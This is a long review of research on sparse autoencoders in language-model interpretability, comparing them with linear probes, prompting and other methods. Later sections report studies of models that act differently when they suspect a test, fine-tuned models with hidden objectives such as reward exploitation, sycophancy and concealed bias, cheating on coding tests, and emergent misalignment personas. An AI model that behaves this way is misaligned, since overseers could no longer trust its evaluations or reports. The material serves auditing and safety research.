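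Another experiment suggests that some of the loss arises because the SAE leaves out something that matters mainly for unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on the OOD prompts with the original SAE and by 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. After a drop from 0.999 to about 0.95, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in twenty, instead of one in a thousand.

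Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a probe with few latents would struggle even with a perfect SAE. It may also be a vague category that depends on the labellers' values, although it would then be surprising that the linear probe works so well on other datasets. The SAE may instead have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form, or have no latents for some of them. Or it may represent misleading patterns as neatly as relevant ones, so that limiting the number of latents doesn't favour the relevant ones.

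The team guessed that several of these were true at once. Distorted or missing concepts would be a reason to build better SAEs. If good SAEs didn't isolate harmful intent at all, the problem would be more basic, because safety researchers want to find concepts like that. The team also pointed out that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which presumably improved the linear probe as well.

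One reader thought the contest was also unfair because the linear probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the concept being tested, whereas the SAE is trained without such labels. The SAE may have learned the model's own notion of harm, which could agree closely with people's notion without being identical. The reader expected the model's notion to predict its behaviour better than people's notion would, and suggested testing whether SAE probes can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

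That would be a better test of whether latents reveal how the model works. But a company that wants to block harmful requests needs to detect harm as people define it, and the linear probe has a real advantage for that purpose. Smith and colleagues note that Apollo Research had also just found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### A toolkit with and without SAEs

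In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of comparison on 113 datasets. Each dataset is a yes-or-no classification task, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one statement follows logically from another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, ranging from logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks.

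The team tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already has the standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once choosing from only the standard methods and once with SAE probes included. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

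Having an extra method to choose from can make the outcome worse because validation scores depend partly on luck. For example, a standard probe might score 0.90 on the test data and an SAE probe 0.88, but if the SAE probe happens to do better on a small validation set, the researcher will pick it and the test score will be 0.02 lower. Combining the methods helps only if validation scores reliably predict where the SAE probe is better, and they did not. Kantamneni and Engels, who sign their forum post as Subhash and Josh, recalled that SAE probes had at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. The wins disappeared when they chose the method by its validation score instead of taking the best test score, so they had probably been due to chance.

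The researchers had not expected SAE probes to win under easy conditions. An SAE discards some information, but its latents might make up for this where a good linear probe is hard to learn. So they cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The procedure now selected SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but average performance still did not improve. They also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because this made the validation labels unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

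Eight of the datasets had altered test data, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often generalised worse to this data than logistic regression did. One task was to recognise sentences containing "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it does not fire on the French phrase. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to several languages, but this example shows that researchers can't assume other latents will.

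The team compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found slightly better probing performance among newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. Subhash and Josh concluded that lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which most new designs aim for, may be a poor measure of how useful an SAE is. The study's breadth makes it stronger evidence than any single contest, and its datasets are the basis of sae-probes, the test that did best in Chanin's audit.

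### Anthropic's classifier for biological misuse

An earlier result was more favourable to SAEs. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. The training prompts were synthetic, and the SAEs were trained on extra biology text to learn more detailed latents for the subject.

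Classifiers that used latents did about as well as those that used raw activations, or slightly better, on synthetic test prompts, but raw activations did better on a set of human prompts. The difference was largest on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64, where latents reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations.

The advantage on synthetic prompts depended on pooling, which means taking each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt instead of its strength on the last token. If an early word activates a latent for bacteria and a later one activates a latent for laboratory equipment, the pooled list includes both. For comparison, the Anthropic team also took the highest value of each raw activation across the prompt.

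Kantamneni and colleagues thought this made the baseline too weak. Single positions in an activation generally don't mean anything alone, so pooling each one separately gives a result with no clear meaning. If two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), the pooled result is (3, 3), which points in a direction that neither token had.

The researchers tested the effect of pooling across tokens on 60 of their own datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the standard methods 2.2% of the time, and pooling raised this to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could also use the whole prompt, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. The researchers had a similar reservation about *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), which reports that SAE probes beat other methods on safety-related data. The SAE probes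 in that paper used many tokens, but the methods they beat used only one.

DeepMind's team gained little from pooling on their own task. They suspected that the token ending the user's turn already contained Gemma's information about harm, which left less to collect from the rest of the prompt. Pooling should help more on tasks where the evidence is spread across the prompt.

Weak baselines explain much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes, but perhaps not their lead on translated and encoded prompts. That result is hard to reconcile with the latent that missed "living room" in French. The SAE used for the probes was trained on 90% biology data, so it may have had better latents for this subject than a general-purpose SAE would. Nobody else could repeat the test without Anthropic's data.

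Another result in the Anthropic report bears on how much latents add. A classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on latents or on the whole activation. The team did not investigate this further, but suggested that shrinkage leaves a small component along every active latent's direction in the error. They also described raw activations as a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most, because an SAE adds considerable complexity.

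### Steering

Golden Gate Claude had made steering the most famous use of SAEs, but Anthropic had not compared SAE steering with simply telling the model to talk about the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with prompting and other methods in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts were written descriptions of latents in DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, so every concept came with a latent that should represent it. Most of the competing methods learned each concept from 144 short texts, half of which contained it.

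To test steering, the researchers gave the model everyday instructions while pushing its activations towards a concept. Another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the score 0. A model that could only talk about the bridge would therefore score badly. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

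They also tested how well each method detects the concept in new texts. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, matched by labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
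| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA adds a small set of trainable weights to the model. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed, learns one direction for both detecting the concept and steering the model toward it.

Prompting steered more than five times as well as SAE latents, but it also beat every other method that edits activations. The comparison with the difference in means counts more against SAEs specifically, because that method also produces a single direction, takes almost no computing power, and still steered better. SAE latents did steer better than linear probes, although the probes were among the best methods at detection in the same benchmark. Evidently, a direction that detects a concept doesn't always make the model express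 it. A forum commenter had seen the same pattern in a 2023 project, where probes classified well but were useless for steering, while the difference in means worked for both.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score comes from the automatic descriptions of their latents. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled texts to find the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as that of a classifier that only counts words. They acknowledge that the descriptions tend to be about particular tokens and miss abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' results. Steering with the better-matched latents worked no better, though.

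Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labelled latents using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured how often it fired in each post and found the tag that this frequency predicted best. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each of the site's subject forums. They steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents and scored the results as AxBench does.

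For several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and far better than AxBench's SAE latents. Prompting still had the best overall score, but the latents nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept. This is good evidence that latents can have the effect their labels suggest, at least when researchers choose both the latent and the label carefully.

The paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", which goes further than its results. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags, which were probably easier. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. They also selected a small number of pairs from an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Their experiment therefore shows that some latents steer well, but someone who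 wants to steer towards a particular concept may still not find one that works. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it better suited to checking what a latent means than to use in products.

Selection also mattered in a larger experiment. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their interpretability scores with their steering scores. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

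The team then picked latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence about the next token. This raised steering scores by 53% over the best earlier selection method, but how interpretable an SAE's latents were no longer correlated with how well the best of them steered. These experiments challenge the expectation that SAEs would offer both understanding and control, by letting a person read what a latent means and then turn it up or down.

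### Removing knowledge and bias

In unlearning, researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. SAEs should suit this task, since researchers could find the latents for a dangerous subject and switch them off. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models, using biology questions from a benchmark that serves as a proxy for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

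Setting the relevant latents to zero was ineffective, perhaps because other latents and the reconstruction error still carried the knowledge. Setting the relevant latents to negative values worked better. Changing a single latent this way could make the model fail some of the questions with very little effect on other subjects. To remove several topics, the researchers had to change several latents at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. They concluded that either the SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete.

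Researchers have kept working on unlearning with SAEs. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a version that overrides latents only under certain conditions. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) proposes contrastive SAEs for more selective unlearning, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines how wide the SAE should be.

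SAEs won one contest of this type. In a 2024 experiment, Karvonen and others tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Switching off SAE latents worked better than the other methods when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues count this as a real success against proper competition, but a niche one, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily.

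In 2024, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and others published SHIFT, a method for removing bias from classifiers trained on biased data, such as short biographies in which every nurse is a woman and every professor a man. The normal remedy is to collect biographies that break the link between gender and profession. SHIFT requires no such examples, because a person instead looks through the latents that the classifier relies on and switches off those that seem to be about gender.

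A later forum post reported that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that SHIFT would succeed on more complicated biases, but he did not think the result refuted the idea behind it. Gender shows up in particular words that anyone can list, and other biases may not. The only other technique he knew of that could work without examples that separate the bias from the intended label was the concept bottleneck network, which makes its decisions using concepts that people have specified.

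He is mainly interested in cases where nobody can easily collect examples that distinguish one learned behavior from another. For instance, a model might learn to tell people either what it believes is correct or what they believe is correct. If people label the training data according to their own beliefs, both behaviors earn the same reward, so nobody can tell from the labels which one the model has learned. Someone who could read the model's latents might be able to tell, and could then switch off the wrong mechanism. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often in practice, because anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could create better data instead.

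This objection is strong for ordinary classifiers but weaker for Marks's example, because better data would have to come from questions on which people know their usual labels are wrong. But his argument shows only that SAEs could be useful there. Nobody in the exchange mentioned a case where SHIFT removed a bias that simpler methods could not.

### What a defeat counts against

Marks also disputed what the DeepMind experiment had shown, in an exchange with Neel Nanda on X that he then copied to the forum. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than linear ones. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He had never found the arguments for that idea very convincing, and he thought its failure showed a limit of interpretability in general more than a fault in SAEs.

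He seems to be right about sparse probing. If harmful intent depends a little on each of a hundred concepts, a probe with 20 latents misses most of them, whereas a linear probe can weight them all. Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether an ideal SAE should do better. Kantamneni and colleagues say that a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

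A perfect SAE would reproduce the activation exactly, so a linear probe trained on its reconstructions would do as well as one trained on the original activations. In DeepMind's experiment, the probe trained on reconstructions did clearly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts. This is evidence against the SAEs themselves, regardless of how many concepts harmful intent involves.

Marks suggested a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this on three of the tasks with altered test data. They took the eight most informative latents for each task and had a language model rank them by relevance, with instructions to mark down any that looked like accidents of the training data. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another,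 far less than the change in the data had lowered it. For "living room", the top-ranked latent did not respond to French, so even a correct choice of latent could not solve the problem. Three tasks judged by a language model are a small sample, but they are the closest to the test Marks wanted.

Nanda replied that he had not changed his view of SAEs because of one experiment. But he argued that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAE probes had come close to linear probes. A large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE is bad at finding it.

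The linear probe's near-perfect score does not settle which of these is true, because the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts could be a blend of many features, none of which is harmful intent. Nanda's argument is therefore strongest as a practical complaint. Whatever the reason, someone who searched these SAEs for a harmful-intent latent would have found a poor detector.

The other disagreement was about whether a simple method's success counts against SAEs in particular or interpretability as a whole. Marks thinks a strong baseline can show both that the SAE's success was less impressive than it looked and that people need interpretability less than they supposed. He doesn't regard a linear probe as an interpretability method if researchers use it only to classify and never examine its direction, so he takes such a probe's success mostly as evidence that interpretability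 is less needed. Arthur Conmy of DeepMind largely agreed and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole, but he also thought SAEs had delivered too little for the effort the field had put into them.

The same distinction applies to the other contests. Prompting beat every method that edits activations, and deleting gendered words doesn't require looking inside the model, so these results count against interpretability in general. That does little to defend SAEs, since a practitioner who can do the job by prompting doesn't need an SAE or any other internal method. Difference in means, however, uses the same activations as an SAE and gives researchers a direction they can study. When it steers better than SAE latents, the SAE is the weaker interpretability tool.

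In nearly all of these contests, the researchers knew in advance which concept they were looking for. They could therefore train a linear probe on labelled examples, which removed the main advantage of an SAE, that it can be trained without labels. One participant in the forum discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. The participant wrote that such methods can give a useful first impression of what a model is doing, but that once researchers have a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled examples will probably serve them better.

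## Case reports: SAEs as a tool for discovery

Many defenders of SAEs came to argue instead that SAEs help researchers work out what to look for. The evidence for this is mostly case reports, in which a team describes one investigation where an SAE helped. When Anthropic presented the Golden Gate Bridge latent in May 2024, people were already arguing about how much such examples prove.

### Casper's ten predictions

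Shortly before Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. On the day the paper appeared, he scored it in a forum post, *EIS XIII* (2024). These are his predictions and his verdicts:

| Prediction | Probability | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether latents look coherent | 99% | Yes |
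| Researchers turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| Inserting the SAE removes abilities that its training data didn't cover | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the training data didn't cover | 5% | No |
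| Detecting anomalies, such as jailbreaks, by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that disturbs the latents | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits, not chosen by looking at latents first | 5% | No |

Casper expected the first three because interpretability researchers had done them before. Most of the others would count only if the SAE competed with existing methods. Fixing a harmful behaviour, for example, would have to work as well as screening the training data. He would have been especially impressed if an SAE had helped repair a sleeper agent, a model with hidden bad behaviour, without any examples of that behaviour in the SAE's training data.

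He gave the paper a score of −0.74 and wrote that it had underperformed his expectations. The score is the number of items achieved, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74, which is the sum of his probabilities. This is a small shortfall, since his probabilities implied about a one in three chance that none of the seven harder items would appear, if those items were independent. But his main complaint doesn't depend on the score. A commenter pointed out that the paper did not compare SAEs with other methods, apart from a brief passage in an appendix.

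Casper called the experiments brilliant and thought SAEs might well provide useful clues about models. But he objected that Anthropic had picked latents that looked interpretable and then shown what they could do. When a reader asked whether steering wasn't already a practical task, he replied that a fair test would fix a list of edits in advance and compare the SAE with other ways of making them. He admitted that the comparison would be awkward because an SAE requires so much computing power before it can make any edits. Later comparisons on fixed tasks mostly supported his doubts.

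In his harshest criticism, he said he had begun to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability work was better explained by "safety washing" (making a company look safer than it is) than by practical safety. As an example of the harm, he mentioned a policy memo that dismissed worries about AI safety because interpretability was supposedly solved. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, and it made the same claim in a letter to President Biden. John Carmack, who signed the letter, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later admitted that the claim was false.

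Readers blamed the firm. One reader noted that Anthropic's paper has a section on the inability to evaluate its results, and that Olah had not called the problem solved when he spoke to the *New York Times*. Nanda thought the firm was lying to governments and had not been misled by Anthropic. Casper accepted these points as basically fair, but still thought that claims like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misconception, and that it was reasonable to ask researchers to write more defensively. The firm made its claim before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper came out, and nobody in the exchange showed that Anthropic's earlier publicity had caused it.

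In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) thought Casper's standard was unreasonable. Anthropic had asked whether the method works on a large model and what it can do, while Casper was asking whether it beats the alternatives. Mowshowitz, too, suspected some cherry-picking, but one of the paper's authors assured him there was none. Anthropic had also published 1,000 randomly selected latents from each of its three SAEs. These samples are a good answer to anyone who doubts that typical latents are interpretable, but they don't show that the latents are useful.

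Mowshowitz expected most of the missing items within a year. In the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, people bet on whether at least eight of the ten would happen by 26 May 2025, for a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market's creator resolved it as "no" after inviting objections.

Some of Casper's tests have little to do with understanding a model. He said himself that better fine-tuning through an SAE wouldn't count as interpretability. Mowshowitz quotes John Pressman, who thought critics had overlooked that an SAE might reveal the concepts a model uses by itself, including some nobody would have looked for.

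### Flaws in datasets

An SAE helped Smith and colleagues at DeepMind find a flaw in their data while they were preparing their experiment on harmful requests. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. When the team checked the data, they found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. They also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the final experiment.

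They doubted that they would have noticed the question marks if they had used only linear probes. They also pointed out that the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model under study. The flaw is in the data, so researchers could use a Gemma SAE to check data intended for a larger model that has no SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries but then checked whether simpler methods would have led to them. One of their datasets contains sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the labels conflicted with a latent that fires on ungrammatical text, and these labels often seemed to be wrong. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict differed from the original label on 25%. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels. But ordinary logistic regression on the activations also identified mislabelled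 sentences.

Another dataset tests whether a classifier can tell human writing from ChatGPT's. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. To see whether a linear probe would have revealed this too, the team ran one on 2.8 million tokens of general text. Its output was highest on punctuation.

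These checks show that an SAE wasn't necessary, but they slightly favour the probe, because the researchers already knew about the flaws when they examined it. The grammar latent also kept an advantage on the mislabelled sentences, where it agreed with the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did, presumably because logistic regression had learned from the wrong labels. Both had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

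Kantamneni and colleagues mention two other advantages of SAEs. Public websites already have descriptions of many latents, and an SAE can separate several independent patterns that a probe combines in one direction. Both are convenient for someone debugging a dataset, but Smith and colleagues thought a simpler method would probably have revealed the flaws in their own data, given more time.

### Personas behind emergent misalignment

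OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment is more ambitious. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training the model on bad advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance. They used an SAE to find out why such narrow training has such broad effects.

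The SAE had 2.1 million latents, and the team trained it on activations from part of GPT-4o's original training text. They gave the model 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

One of the ten latents fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to adopt a persona. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Six of the other nine have some connection to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it,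 so the model takes on their other traits too.

The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the standard test still found no misalignment. In the main experiments, the test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues became more optimistic about SAEs through this work and said that they had made progress faster than with simpler ways of finding directions, although this was an impression they did not test by measurement. When they trained a version of the reasoning model o3-mini to give bad answers, the phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning, so anyone reading it could have guessed without an SAE that personas were involved. The steering experiments are much better evidence that personas cause the behaviour.

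The team acknowledged that this was a relatively easy investigation. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that brought it out, and could compare the model before and after a brief period of training. To see how much depended on the test questions, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100. A researcher who didn't know what was wrong might have noticed them by reading the 100 descriptions, but would then have needed another way to test their effects.

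Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since found much the same pattern in four open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they report that misalignment training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the origins of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These findings make it unlikely that OpenAI's result was specific to one model or one SAE.

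### Checks on models before release

Anthropic has used SAEs to investigate its own models for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could look safer than it is. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report released with the model in 2025, compares the model's latents at different stages of training. Over the course of training, a latent for "fake or suspicious content" became more active on tests that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. One of these tests was a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail, according to Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

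The researchers then suppressed this latent and other directions related to evaluation awareness. This made the model less likely to mention being tested, and in some tests it misbehaved more. In one scenario, the model normally refused to use personal data marked "Do Not Use", but with the latent suppressed it used the data while acknowledging that this violated the policy. The strongest effects were clearly larger than those from suppressing random latents at the same strength.

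Other results from the investigation were weaker. To see whether the latents also matter without intervention, Anthropic sampled ten responses per prompt from an earlier version of the model, using 100 test prompts. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of four latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the suppressed directions mixed evaluation awareness with good behaviour, so the experiment may have partly suppressed good behaviour directly.

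An alternative to the SAE was available here too. The researchers derived other directions by comparing the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario real and one that calls it fictional. Suppressing the real-versus-fictional direction also increased several kinds of misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.5 often said openly that it suspected a test, so the researchers could have formed the hypothesis by reading its answers and tested it without an SAE. The SAE did let them see what had changed inside the model during training without specifying each concept in advance.

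The finding only partly held for the next large model. Tim Hua, who has run similar experiments, noted on the Alignment Forum that the same kind of steering made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less but hardly affected its misbehaviour. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled these tests. Hua guessed, without much confidence, that this made the newer model's good behaviour depend less on thinking it was being tested.

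Researchers were still using SAEs for discovery in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model, with latents for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers used gradients to find the latents that mattered for particular behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. A linear probe could also establish this, since researchers have labelled examples of both. An article in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) nevertheless introduces SAEs as "a valuable tool".

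### A kind of clustering

The toxic persona latent can lead researchers toward a correct explanation even if it isn't one of GPT-4o's own units. This fits the view that SAEs are a kind of clustering.

In a weekend experiment, StefanHex compared SAEs with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means sorts activations into groups and approximates each activation by its group's average, much like an SAE with one active latent. It explained 72 to 87% of the variance in the activations, which was about as good as a basic SAE but worse than improved SAE designs. StefanHex didn't consider this result evidence for or against SAEs.

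The forum participant who had proposed the comparison with clustering wasn't sure that SAEs generate hypotheses better than other techniques. Black-box methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, not its activations or an expensive SAE. The participant thought these methods might eventually fail on questions they can answer today, and saw this as a reason to keep working on interpretability.

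Marks agreed with most of this and said he had always treated SAEs as fancy clustering, loosely connected to a model's internal mechanisms. He accepted that people who had hoped for enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed. But he doubted that complete and exact interpretability would be much more valuable than the vague kind. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful.

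This seems right for discovery, because researchers can check a vague suggestion by other means. It is less convincing for monitoring, where a detector that misses some cases could be of little use.

Marks, though a supporter of SAEs, also didn't think that discovery was the main reason to study interpretability. He guessed that only about 35% of the field's expected value comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated, and suspected that Nanda and the other participant would attribute nearly all of its value to this. He saw more value in controlling known mechanisms that researchers can't isolate with data, which is the aim of SHIFT. Nanda thought that most of the good applications of SAEs so far were in discovery, and leaned towards making it the field's central focus. Neither of them offered a calculation to support his view.

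### Auditing games

Anthropic set up a more controlled test of discovery in 2025. Marks and others trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it, and to conceal this when questioned. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

SAE-based techniques at first seemed the best tool for the task. But the organisers later found that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, also worked well on the training data. Marks concluded that people can learn more from training data by ordinary means than he had realised.

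Like the other cases, a game with one model can show that an SAE sometimes helps, but not how often it fails. Nobody knows how many researchers have searched through latents, found nothing and didn't publish. A success also doesn't show whether another tool would have worked as well, unless someone tries one on the same problem.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, measured both in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

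The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. SAEs helped little with any of the four types of model.

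A case where an SAE helped could be misleading if it is reported without results from other tools. For a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. With the SAE, it noticed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, then questioned the model about AI policy until it found the bias. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

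The agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead. A more capable agent or a human expert might have followed up on the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of what the tools reveal as the agents improve.

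The SAE tool was also limited. It reported which latents were active on 50 generic prompts, using a public SAE that another company had trained for the original Llama model. OpenAI's search for personas and Anthropic's study of Sonnet 4.5 had compared latents before and after fine-tuning, but this tool didn't. AuditBench is therefore evidence against giving an agent a list of active latents, but it didn't test the comparison used in the two most impressive cases.

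## What researchers said and did as the evidence came in

Between 2024 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved away from trying to decompose models completely, and only some of their reasons had to do with SAEs. Such choices are some evidence about a method, because people who work with it every day learn things about it that they never publish. They are weaker evidence than an experiment, because researchers may drop a good method when something more urgent comes up, or keep a poor one because they have already built the software.

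### Optimism with reservations

In 2024, most of the people building SAEs were cautiously optimistic. When Bushnaq complained about how much inserting an SAE damages a language model's predictions, Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of DeepMind largely agreed. Gao wanted to judge SAEs on reconstruction and also on whether people can write explanations that are necessary and sufficient for a latent to fire. Nanda said that nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs, but he guessed that they could be useful anyway.

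Lewis Smith, who built SAEs, had stronger doubts about them than he expressed in his August 2024 essay. He later wrote that he had hedged to avoid publishing something called "here's why SAEs are doomed".

Seven months after that essay, Smith, Nanda and the rest of the DeepMind team announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. They published the decision with their experiment on harmful requests, and many readers took the experiment to be the reason. Nanda said it was only one factor, and his team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. Several other attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks, including unlearning, had failed. Researchers kept finding faults in the latents, such as absorption and missing features. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery.

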